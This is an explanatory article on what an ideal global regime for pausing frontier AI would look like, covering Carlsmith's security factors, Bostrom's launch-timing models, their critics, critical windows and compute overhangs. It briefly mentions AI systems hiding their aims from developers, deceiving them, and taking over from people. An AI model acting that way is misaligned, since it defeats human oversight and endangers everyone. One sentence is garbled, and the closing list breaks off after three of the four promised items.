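# What an ideal global regime for slowing or pausing frontier AI would look like

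## What capability restraint is and what makes a regime ideal

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, and the leading ones openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is a further step, AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Some researchers fear that people could lose control of such systems before anyone has learned how to make them safe. One response is capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping the growth of AI capabilities to allow more time for safety work. The term covers both a single company postponing a project and a treaty halting the whole field.

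Much of the argument about restraint concerns whether rival companies and states would go along with it. A prior question is what the world should do if it could slow, stop and restart frontier AI development at will. It would have to decide when to hold back and for how long, which kinds of work to stop, and what evidence should persuade it to resume. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, considers this idealised case in his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* before turning to real-world conditions.

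### Compute, training and algorithms

Developers produce a frontier system mainly by training it. They run a learning procedure that uses enormous quantities of data to adjust the system's internal numbers until it performs well. The computing power this takes is called compute, and engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Running the finished system for users, known as inference, also takes compute. Frontier training runs, which produce the most capable systems, are very expensive and need specialised chips in large data centres. The supply of those chips depends heavily on a few firms, such as the manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print the chips. Governments can therefore find, count and inspect compute more easily than anything else that goes into AI.

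Algorithmic progress is harder to see. Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, a result that takes a thousand chips today would take about 125 in two years. The figure describes past conditions. Carlsmith expects a pause to slow such progress, since researchers need compute for their experiments, but AI systems that do research themselves could speed it up.

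### Restraint beside safety progress and risk evaluation

Slowing down does not make AI safe on its own. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, treats capability restraint as one of three "security factors" on which a civilisation's chances depend. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development carries. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

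He uses a simple model to relate safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint. Every AI developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or released so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it can build and release safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, for instance through better control over what an AI system is motivated to do or tighter limits on what it could do if it misbehaved. Risk evaluation locates the frontier and the edge of the range, using tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts and safety cases (documented arguments, with evidence, that a specified step of development is acceptably safe). Restraint holds the frontier back when it would otherwise cross that edge. It can come from caution inside one company, limits on a developer's chips, money or staff, agreements between rivals,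 government enforcement, or public pressure such as boycotts.

Carlsmith compares frontier AI development to an expedition through a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight (risk evaluation). Restraint is their ability to stand still until the path is clear. In this comparison, standing still achieves little if nobody uses the lamp, and it is hard to know when to stop if the flashlight fails.

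Carlsmith acknowledges that the model is crude. It puts all AI capability on one scale, although a system can be superb at chemistry and poor at planning, and it treats safety as a sharp threshold, although in practice there are only higher and lower probabilities of failure. The idea behind it predates current AI. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term "differential technological development", a policy of holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Carlsmith's scheme applies much the same policy to a single technology, although the dangerous work and the protective work often use the same systems.

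### The basic case

The argument for restraint has few steps:

1. Before developers build each new generation of AI, they need to know how to keep that generation under human control.
2. Finding out takes time.
3. In some realistic scenarios, development at its default pace leaves too little time.
4. In those scenarios people lose control of AI, and humanity dies or permanently loses its power over its own future.
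5. So in those scenarios humanity survives only if it slows down.

On the second step, the time available for safety research would still matter even if AI systems soon did that research themselves, far faster than human scientists, because automated research also takes time. Carlsmith puts great hope in automated research, since human researchers are scarce and slow. He writes that accepting the first four steps but still opposing restraint amounts to saying "our plan is to die" in the scenarios in question.

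The conclusion is narrower than that phrase suggests, because it covers only some scenarios and doesn't estimate how common they are. If safety work would have kept pace anyway, restraint has drawbacks and no benefit, and nobody can be certain in advance which kind of scenario we are in. Carlsmith also concedes in a note that restraint can make matters worse. The five steps most directly support having the option to stop, which he calls "building the brakes", and using it if the evidence of danger grows. Deciding whether to use it at a given moment requires comparing the drawbacks of each choice, which the basic case does not do.

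The case for restraint assumes that loss of control is a serious possibility. In *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the introduction to his essay series, Carlsmith describes an outcome in which AI agents acting on their own become the dominant actors on the planet, and people end up sidelined or dead. Anyone who thinks this fanciful can consistently reject the conclusion too. The best-known example is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI. The journal American Affairs quotes his quip that before "God-like AI" the field must first get through "Dog-like AI". On that view, a halt would sacrifice useful progress to an unproven fear and set a bad precedent for science. Carlsmith assumes the premise without trying to refute this view, and asks skeptics what would change their minds and what they would think of restraint if something did.

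*Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, starts from substantial uncertainty about the danger of AI that automates AI research. It recommends that the United States take inexpensive steps now so that it could slow such work later if the risks turn out to be serious.

Other people accept the premise but still dismiss restraint. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace observed that people who worried about AI risk had tended to treat slowing down as out of the question because it would mean coordinating so many people. She thought the first guess about trying to slow some AI research should instead be a strong "probably", though she held no firm view on whether anyone should do it. The objection she was answering concerns feasibility, which an idealised regime takes for granted. Such a regime is worth studying largely because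 it leaves only the question of whether people should want the delay.

### One actor or many

Carlsmith describes two ways a single company or country can hold back on its own. If it is well ahead of its rivals, it can use its lead to work on safety without falling behind. Or it can drop out of the race and let the others pass. It might do so because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, wants to ease the pressure on the others, or wants to act as it would wish everyone in its position to act. It can still publish safety research after dropping out.

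A developer can slow down while it is ahead, or drop out entirely, without anyone else's agreement. That is a great advantage, but either course gives little protection. A developer with a six-month lead can delay for only six months before others catch up, and leads may be short if everyone is racing hard to gain one. When a cautious developer drops out, the developers that remain create the same danger as before.

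Collective restraint means that several actors slow down because of an arrangement among themselves or with an outside authority. Within one country, that authority already exists. Carlsmith sketches a system in which a company must submit a safety case to a neutral regulator and get approval before it takes a potentially dangerous step. Governments already regulate aircraft and nuclear power in roughly this way, and the regulator need not build any AI itself. He is fairly pessimistic about such national rules, but more hopeful about them than about anything international.

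National rules apply only within a country's borders. No body has the authority over states that a government has over companies, and Carlsmith doubts that the world should want one. The existing tools are partial ones, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention and other treaties, inspection bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and export controls. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that focuses on the dangers of superintelligence, have drafted a full international scheme. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes halting dangerous advances until development can go on without the risks, while people keep the safe AI applications they already have.

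Rivals may want such an agreement if each prefers to wait when it expects the other to wait. Carlsmith gives an example in which two countries could each build superintelligence. The first country believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds alone, 60% if its competitor gets there first, and 10% if both go slowly. It would also rather lead the resulting world than live under the other's leadership. If it expects its competitor to rush, it should rush too, since that lowers the risk of extinction and improves the outcome if humanity survives. If it expects its competitor to wait, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and leading the world may well not be worth that. When the other side reasons the same way, both rushing and both waiting are stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It differs from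 the prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people picture the AI race, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by breaking ranks whatever the other does.

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how mutual restraint can serve each side's own interest, which makes an agreement easier to keep than the usual picture implies. This argument does not apply to a government that thinks the danger is imaginary, because it would rush no matter what the others did and would not want a joint slowdown.

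### The three stipulations

The ideal regime is collective restraint at its widest. Carlsmith defines it by three stipulations.

An ideal regime is fully effective, meaning that every company, government and laboratory that could build the restricted systems complies. One real difficulty this removes is hidden research. Inspectors can find a data centre, but a small team improving algorithms in secret is far harder to detect, and every improvement lowers the amount of compute a forbidden project needs.

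In an ideal regime, people also decide rationally when to start and stop restraint. They slow AI when the benefits of waiting outweigh the drawbacks, and let it proceed when they no longer do. Carlsmith is thinking more of a decision that people face again at each new level of capability than of one long pause with a single end. This assumption sets aside the possibility that a real government changes hands and its new leader pulls out of an agreement for reasons unrelated to the evidence on safety.

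Finally, the ideal regime has no side effects beyond the delay itself. An international apparatus strong enough to hold back every great power could be used to dominate others, and concentrated power is one of Carlsmith's central worries about restraint in practice. He refers at one point to "minimum" side effects, which is slightly looser, but the strict version is easier to reason with because every cost in the analysis must then come from the delay.

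These assumptions perfect one of the three security factors and leave the other two largely unchanged. Safety research still advances only as fast as researchers and their tools allow, and risk evaluation is still weak, because even rational decision-makers may have poor evidence. The rest of the world also stays the same. Carlsmith points out that this is odd, since a civilisation able to coordinate perfectly over AI would presumably have dealt with some of its other dangers, yet the model keeps the present risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Keeping them is useful because it separates the effects of delay from the effects of general wisdom.

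### What delay costs even in the ideal case

In Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*|

Avoiding loss of control is one goal, and getting the main benefits of superintelligent AI is another. Permanent restraint could meet the first goal but would give up much of the second. Even temporary restraint delays the benefits. If safe superintelligence would cure diseases and lengthen lives, some of the people who die during the wait would have lived had it come sooner. Their deaths count against the regime even when everyone obeys it and nobody abuses it, and how long a wait is justified despite them depends on arithmetic as well as values.

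Civilisation as a whole also faces risks during a delay, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that safe superintelligence might have helped to prevent. Carlsmith adds that the years just after superintelligence arrives could be dangerous too, so an early arrival would not remove these threats immediately.

No one knows how large the danger from AI is. Carlsmith separates what a civilisation can improve, such as its caution and its research, from what he calls the problem profile, the technical facts that determine how hard AI is to control. One such fact is which training methods produce systems that hide their real aims from their developers. Restraint cannot change these facts, but it can give researchers time to discover them. Until they do, the people in charge of even a perfect regime have to estimate both the danger and how much another year of research would reduce it.

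## How long to wait

Even an ideal regime has to weigh the safety it gains by waiting against the background risk, which is the yearly chance of death, or of a catastrophe for civilisation, from causes other than advanced AI. Delay is worthwhile only as long as it lowers AI risk by more than the background risk it adds. We can use this rule and some simple calculus to work out how many years to wait.

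### The waiting rule

Suppose that the launch of superintelligence is a single event and that the regime can choose its date. Let P(t) be the chance that a launch t years from now ends in catastrophe, and let m be the background risk per year. To reach a good outcome, people have to survive the wait and then survive the launch. The chance of surviving t years of a steady risk m is exp(−mt), so the chance of a good outcome is proportional to

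exp(−mt) × (1 − P(t)).

Taking the derivative shows that a longer wait improves the odds as long as P is falling faster than m(1 − P) per year. The term m(1 − P) is the risk added by each year of waiting. It is slightly less than m because a disaster during the wait makes no difference in the cases where the launch would have failed anyway.

Now suppose that safety research shrinks the risk at a constant proportional rate k, so that P falls by kP per year. The fall is steep at first and flattens out as the remaining risk gets smaller. Benefit and cost are equal when the risk reaches

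P* = m / (m + k),

and at that point the regime should stop waiting. The starting risk does not appear in this formula. A more dangerous technology takes longer to reach P*, but the acceptable risk at launch is the same.

For example, if the risk starts at 20% and k is 10% a year, waiting initially reduces AI risk at a rate of two percentage points a year. Whether that is worthwhile depends on m, for which there are three candidate values. Carlsmith puts the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century, rounded up from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of about 6%. For the death of individuals, Carlsmith uses 0.75% a year, while Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses 2.5%.

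| Background risk per year | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait | Chance of a good outcome if launched now | Chance after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (civilisation, Carlsmith) | 1% | 30 years | 80% | 96% |
| 0.75% (individuals, Carlsmith) | 7% | 10.5 years | 80% | 86% |
| 2.5% (individuals, Bostrom) | 20% | none | 80% | 80% |

Most of civilisation's gain from delay comes in the first ten years, when the chance of a good outcome rises from 80% to 92%. It reaches 95% after twenty years and 96% after thirty. Ending the delay a decade too soon would therefore lose little of the gain, far less than never delaying at all.

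The length of the wait is sensitive to the formula's inputs. If the background risk to civilisation were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the wait would shrink from 30 years to about eight. With a starting risk of 20%, waiting is worthwhile only if k is more than four times m. Nobody has measured k, and the formula assumes it is constant, although research may speed up or run into problems it cannot solve.

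The rule also assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk. If superintelligence removed only part of it, only that part would count against waiting. And the background risk could change during the wait. Carlsmith thinks AI short of superintelligence might lower it, but he also expects the danger of a biological catastrophe to rise as AI gives more people the relevant skills.

### Why the two death rates differ

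Carlsmith's 0.75% is the current annual death rate, about 60 million deaths in a population of about eight billion. Bostrom instead starts from the average remaining life, which he rounds to 40 years because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that everyone faces the same chance of death every year, and a constant chance of one in 40, or 2.5%, gives an average of 40 more years.

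Real mortality rises steeply with age. A 30-year-old is very unlikely to die this year and quite likely to die in their seventies or eighties. A constant rate moves many of those late deaths forward into the years of a possible pause. At 2.5%, about 200 million people would die in the first year. Bostrom's own introduction gives the actual figure as 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is just under 0.8% of the population.

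Carlsmith considers Bostrom's figure significantly too high, although he says he hasn't fully traced the source of the difference. He is right for a delay of a few years. Over several decades, his own figure becomes too low because people alive today will grow old, and a constant annual death rate of 0.75% would give them an average of 133 more years. A model with death rates by age would avoid both errors, and its answer for a short pause would be much closer to Carlsmith's.

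### To build or never to build

Bostrom objects to the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play goes home unharmed. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without the operation, the patient still dies, only later.

His first model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people live another 40 years on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives an average of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

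(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6%.

The 97% threshold comes almost entirely from the assumed 1,400 years. When Bostrom supposes that superintelligence adds only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold drops to 33%. The 97% figure also compares launching now only with never launching, so it can't be used to decide whether to launch now or in five years.

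### Choosing a date

The second model adds that choice. Bostrom assumes a yearly death rate m₀ of 2.5% before the launch and m₁ of about 0.07% after a successful one, and adds up the years people can expect on each side of the launch date. The best moment to launch comes when the AI risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

This is the waiting rule with a small correction, because people still die after a successful launch and the years before it have value too. The table shows some of his results. The columns are the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and the rows are the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

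| Safety progress per year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | never |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
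| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

The entry of 8.1 months, for a 20% risk and 10% progress, corresponds to the worked example in which the simple rule gave no wait. The correction for m₁ accounts for part of the gap. The rest arises because a risk that is 10% lower after a full year has been shrinking at a continuous rate of about 10.5%. (A column for 95% risk, left out here, contains what looks like a misprint: 14.3 years at 1% progress, where Bostrom's formula gives about 31.)

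In the 50% column, the wait lengthens and then shortens as safety progress speeds up. When safety work removes 1% of the risk a year, the acceptable risk at launch is 69%. The risk of launching today is already below that, so waiting would lose more lives than it saved. At 10% a year, the acceptable risk drops to 19%, and reaching it takes 9.4 years. At 90% a year, it drops to 1%, but reaching it takes less than two years. The longest wait, a little under ten years, comes when progress is between 7% and 8% a year. The wait is shorter at slower rates because waiting achieves little, and at faster rates because the work is soon done.

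Launching early when progress is slow is a grim optimum. It means accepting a 50% chance that everyone dies because, on these numbers, most people now alive would otherwise die of something else first.

The length of the wait depends heavily on the assumed death rate. For a 20% risk and 10% progress, Bostrom's formula gives 8.1 months at a death rate of 2.5%, but 11.4 years at Carlsmith's 0.75%. Bostrom similarly writes that if people became confident that medicine would soon cut age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence, a wait of 50 years could make sense, because it would carry no more risk of death than about ten years does now.

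### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

The calculations so far have counted a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people care less about the far future, and Bostrom represents this with a discount rate of 3% a year. Forty more years of life are then worth about 18 present years, and 1,400 years are worth about 33. A successful launch now multiplies the value of a life by less than two instead of by 35, so people have more to lose by gambling and the best launch date moves later.

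Life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer. Bostrom's next model keeps the discount rate and makes each year after the launch twice as good. This moves the best launch date earlier, but only up to a limit. With a discount rate of 3% and safety progress of 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at a risk above about 34%, because waiting would still raise the chance of reaching that future. If life after the launch would be much better, discounting can favor launching earlier instead of later, because impatient people want the better life to begin soon.

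Finally, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Bostrom accounts for this with a standard formula from economics in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. He bases the rate of decline on studies of how people value length of life. At his middle setting, doubling someone's remaining life makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so they would refuse the coin toss.

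The next table follows five cases through the four models. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Model | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress | 80% risk, 1% progress | 50% risk, 50% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | now | 14.3 years | 3.9 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years | 3.9 years |
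| With life twice as good | now | 6.7 years | now | 27.1 years | 3.2 years |
| With risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years | 3.6 years |

The refinements hardly matter when safety progress is quick, but when it is slow, the best wait for the same facts can range from nothing to 29 years in one case and from 14 to 76 years in another. A delay of 76 years would outlast nearly everyone whose interests the model includes. Bostrom emphasises that most waits are modest, usually under ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. That is a fair summary of the tables, but a government that did not know whether safety progress would be 1% or 10% a year could not use them to choose a wait.

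Risk aversion changes the danger at launch less than one might expect. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, even the fairly cautious people in the last model would launch after 8.4 years, accepting a 20.6% chance of extinction. With progress of 50% a year, they would wait until the risk was about 4%.

These models keep the pace of safety work constant; in later ones Bostrom lets it vary by stage and adds safety tests.

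### Two earlier models

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, set the problem up this way before Bostrom, weighing the risk that builds up while humanity waits against the one-off risk of the launch. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The example above fits this, since the acceptable risk for civilisation rises from 1% to 9% if the background risk rises from 0.1% to 1% a year.

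Binder also concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity should. An individual's yearly chance of dying is higher than civilisation's, so waiting is more dangerous for someone who cares only about their own life. Binder therefore raised the possibility that sharing safety techniques does not always reduce the danger, presumably because a partial improvement could lead a selfish actor to launch at a risk that is still too high for everyone else.

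According to Bostrom's summary, Charles Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma* models a planner who must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same chance of extinction in every year of use. Waiting does not make this AI any safer, so the model cannot determine how long a pause should be. As in Bostrom's model, though, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra benefits lose their value. The tolerable risk also rises greatly if AI lowers mortality.

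### Existing people and future people

Bostrom's models take a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people alive now. He contrasts it with an impersonal perspective, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. The choice between them largely decides which background risk belongs in the waiting rule. When someone dies during a pause, that person loses their whole future, but humanity continues. If humanity's long future matters most, the serious risk in waiting is a catastrophe that ends it. In the worked example, switching to the impersonal perspective lowers m from 0.75% to 0.1% and lengthens the wait from about ten years to thirty.

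The person-affecting view has serious defenders, who hold that morality is about making people's lives go well and that someone who never comes into existence has lost nothing. They can still regard extinction as terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but not because it would prevent all later generations from existing.

In a footnote, Bostrom lets the probability of catastrophe stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that accounting, a 20% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of one person in five. But losing one person in five would leave more than six billion survivors who could rebuild and have children, while a 20% chance of extinction puts the whole future of the species at risk. Anyone who cares about that difference has a reason to wait longer than the tables indicate.

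Carlsmith calls it "a morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when the future of humanity is at risk. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile from an impersonal perspective if they lower the risk of extinction. He had planned to include an impersonal analysis in the new paper but dropped it because the text was already too long.

Carlsmith notes that the impersonal version treats reaching a flourishing world with superintelligence as the central aim of civilisation, which many people would dispute. Someone who thinks a future without superintelligence could be just as good has less reason to hurry, or to launch at all.

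### Old and young

Even among people alive today, the best launch date varies, and an average obscures this. With a starting risk of 50%, safety progress of 10% a year and Bostrom's constant death rates, the simple rule implies that someone with ten years left should want to launch immediately, because their background risk is 10% a year. Someone with 60 years left has a background risk of about 1.7% a year and should want to wait more than twelve years. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable generally gain from an earlier launch, while the young and comfortable gain from a later one.

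Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to whoever is worst off, is one way to settle the conflict. Bostrom thinks it favours an earlier launch, since the worst off have less to lose and the sick and elderly cannot wait for better odds. He argues that the younger populations of poor countries do not reverse this, because people there still have fewer years left on average.

Much then depends on who counts as worst off. If the worst off are the people with the fewest years left, the old get more weight and the launch moves earlier, but if they are the people who have lived the fewest years so far, the young get more weight and it moves later. Bostrom rejects the second measure. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that extends life to 50, and there is only one dose. He argues that it seems wrong for the 10-year-old to have the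 stronger claim.

He gives more attention to what he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. This view would make the best delay considerably longer, because extra centuries would be worth much less and the young would stand to lose a normal lifespan that the old had already had. Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it doesn't show whether they would put their grandchildren at risk to extend them.

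Bostrom argues that such family ties may roughly cancel out, because grandparents want the young to be safe and the young want their grandparents to live. But this argument applies only to relatives who are already alive. Parents who hope for grandchildren not yet born have a stake in the future that no opposing interest offsets.

### Do people want what the models assume?

The models measure a good outcome in quality-adjusted years of life. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that most people do not see their interests that way. He expects that ordinary people, if asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and certainly would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to override people on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests.

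Carlsmith has a similar doubt. If Bostrom's models described people correctly, he writes, people should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, but they plainly are not, and it isn't clear that they are making a mistake. Some people reply that anyone who cares that much could arrange to be frozen after death in the hope of being revived. Carlsmith calculates that even a 50% chance of revival would only halve the background risk, and he thinks the real chance is well below 50%.

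Häggström also objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, an omission he calls elitist. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step, though he would not require everyone's agreement, since that would amount to a ban. He also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of making a bold claim (here, that the world should hurry) and retreating under attack to a modest one (that Bostrom merely worked out what follows from a particular moral view).

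Some of this criticism overstates the paper. Häggström says Bostrom's results include an immediate launch at a 95% risk of catastrophe. In the basic timing model, launching immediately at that risk is the best choice only if safety work makes no progress. If safety work removes just 0.1% of the risk each year, the best choice is to wait almost 17 years. But the point about preferences does not depend on that case.

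Readers raised similar objections in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and Bostrom replied to several. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He sees it as one component of a more complex position, perhaps one faction in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to study such components separately. He agreed that people have preferences about their children and the survival of the world, but said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. On who should decide, he pointed out that a patient who makes the final choice about surgery can still benefit from an analysis of the risks.

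One reader predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in support of faster AI development, which Bostrom agreed was plausible. Another argued that, by the paper's reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom reasonably defends studying one moral view at a time, though this approach limits what the results can support. They show what living people should want if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives, but a regime that governs on behalf of humanity needs a broader standard.

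### Several years of delay

Carlsmith concludes that an ideally coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for at least a few years, and potentially quite a bit longer, though he doesn't work through every combination of assumptions. With background risks of 0.1% for civilisation and 0.75% for individuals, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers AI risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to achieve for some years, if not for decades, because researchers could start with the easiest problems. His main reservation is that the world might become much more dangerous during the pause for reasons unrelated to loss of control.

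The arithmetic supports his conclusion over a wide range of assumptions. A starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year justify about eight years of delay even if the background risk to civilisation is ten times his estimate. The conclusion would fail if safety research were nearly useless or the starting risk were low.

The second possibility is why he criticises some advocates of restraint, who speak as if a delay would be worthwhile even at a risk of 1% or less, whatever the pace of safety work. In the worked example, the acceptable risk for civilisation was just under 1%, so a regime that started at 1% would have reason to wait about five weeks.

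Carlsmith also warns against absolute standards for ending a delay, such as a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement among experts. If the regime in the example refused to launch until the risk had fallen from 20% to 0.1%, it would wait 53 years instead of 30, and civilisation's chance of a good outcome would drop from 96% to just under 95%. People alive today would lose much more. At a death rate of 0.75% a year, their chance of living to see a safe launch would be 67%, compared with 86% after a wait of ten and a half years and 80% with an immediate launch.

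## When to slow down

The worked examples for the waiting rule assumed that safety research removes the same share of the remaining risk every year, whatever AI systems exist at the time. But what researchers can learn depends heavily on the systems available to study. To find out whether an AI would deceive its developers, for instance, they need one capable of deception. A year of delay may therefore reduce the risk much more at some levels of capability than at others.

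### Critical windows

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026), the blogger felipecalerof proposes a theory of timing based on critical windows, the ranges of capabilities just short of dangerous ones in which preparation achieves most. For alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, the window probably comes late, because researchers can then experiment on systems close to the ones that worry them, and AI is at its most useful as a research assistant. For unemployment, the window may open when job losses begin, because political support for measures such as unemployment pay is strongest then.

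On this view, a slowdown should provide as much useful time as possible inside the window. The main example is a six-month ban on training runs above a certain capability. Suppose AI would enter the window 24 months from now and leave it at 36 months, when it would become dangerous. The table compares two ways to use six months of delay.

| Policy | Enters window | Leaves window | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
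| No restraint | month 24 | month 36 | 12 months |
| Six-month pause starting now | month 30 | month 42 | 12 months |
| Two-thirds of normal speed inside the window | month 24 | month 42 | 18 months |

Both policies postpone the dangerous systems to month 42. The early pause delays all later progress without slowing it, so AI crosses the window as quickly as before. The later slowdown makes AI take longer to cross the window and adds six months of the most productive work.

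The early pause still has some value, because some preparation depends on calendar time and hardly at all on how capable AI is. Legislators need time to pass laws, for example, and inspectors need time to train. Time inside the window is also dangerous because, as felipecalerof warns, it gives thieves longer to steal a powerful system and less careful developers longer to catch up. Spending time there without doing useful work could therefore make matters worse.

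### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known proposal for a pause had the same timing problem as the example. In 2023, soon after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Thousands of people signed it, including many AI scientists.

Later that year, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all considered the technology dangerous. According to *Pause For Thought*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause. The letter was a compromise that people had signed to show support for various other positions.

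Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare before training their next big model anyway, so a six-month pause might not have delayed anything. If it had, the companies would have resumed from roughly the same place, with better hardware available. The letter may still have been useful as a public warning, but the debaters had good reasons to reject its proposed schedule.

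The debate also produced a better-timed version, the "surgical pause", which would start just before AI becomes dangerous. Its supporters want a leading developer or country to pause for almost as long as its lead over less careful rivals. In an ideal global regime there would be no such rivals, so the only question would be when to start.

### How an overhang builds up

An overhang is progress in chips and algorithms that builds up unused during a restriction and allows a jump in AI capabilities when the restriction ends. If a regime bans only large training runs, engineers keep designing better chips and building data centres, and researchers keep finding more efficient training methods. The ban may slow the search for new methods a little, since researchers have fewer large models to test them on.

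Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. After a six-month pause, the same budget buys the equivalent of almost twice as much computing. Developers also have a reason to spend more, because each training run should now bring a bigger improvement. Capabilities then rise faster than they would have without the pause, though felipecalerof does not expect them to catch up completely.

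If this burst comes inside the critical window, the pause shortens the time developers spend there. In the earlier example, developers who made up three of the six lost months while crossing the window would spend nine months in it instead of twelve. If the window is further away, the overhang has time to run out before developers reach it, and the effect of the pause returns to roughly zero.

A sudden jump in capability is also dangerous in itself. Gradual progress lets developers find faults in relatively simple systems before they build stronger ones. After a long pause, they might go straight to a system far beyond anything they had tested, and the public would have had no chance to get used to the stages in between.

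As an overhang grows, the restriction also becomes harder to enforce. The forbidden capability gets cheaper, so more companies and governments can afford it, and anyone who breaks the limit can expect a larger leap. Carlsmith calculates that, at the eight-month rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. In the extreme case Bostrom mentions, a pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware and nobody can control it.

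An ideal regime has no enforcement problem because everyone complies, but lifting all its limits at once could still cause a jump in AI capabilities. The regime can avoid this by raising the limits in steps, so a delay takes longer to end than the simple models suggest.

### Slowing down or freezing

felipecalerof generally prefers a gradual slowdown to a complete stop. One form would be a limit on compute that rises every year at a rate the authorities can adjust. The unused potential still grows under such a limit, but developers use some of it as they go. They also continue to learn where the dangers lie, whereas a freeze that starts too early leaves everyone studying the same systems and no better informed about what comes next.

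Once researchers have learned most of what they can from systems at a given level of capability, they may need slightly stronger ones to make further progress on preparation. The critical window then moves to a higher level of capability, and a regime should let developers advance to it slowly.

A freeze is still the better choice in some circumstances. felipecalerof lists four:

- Harm appears abruptly as capability rises.
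- Research does not become much more productive near the danger.
- There are no warning signs of where the danger begins.
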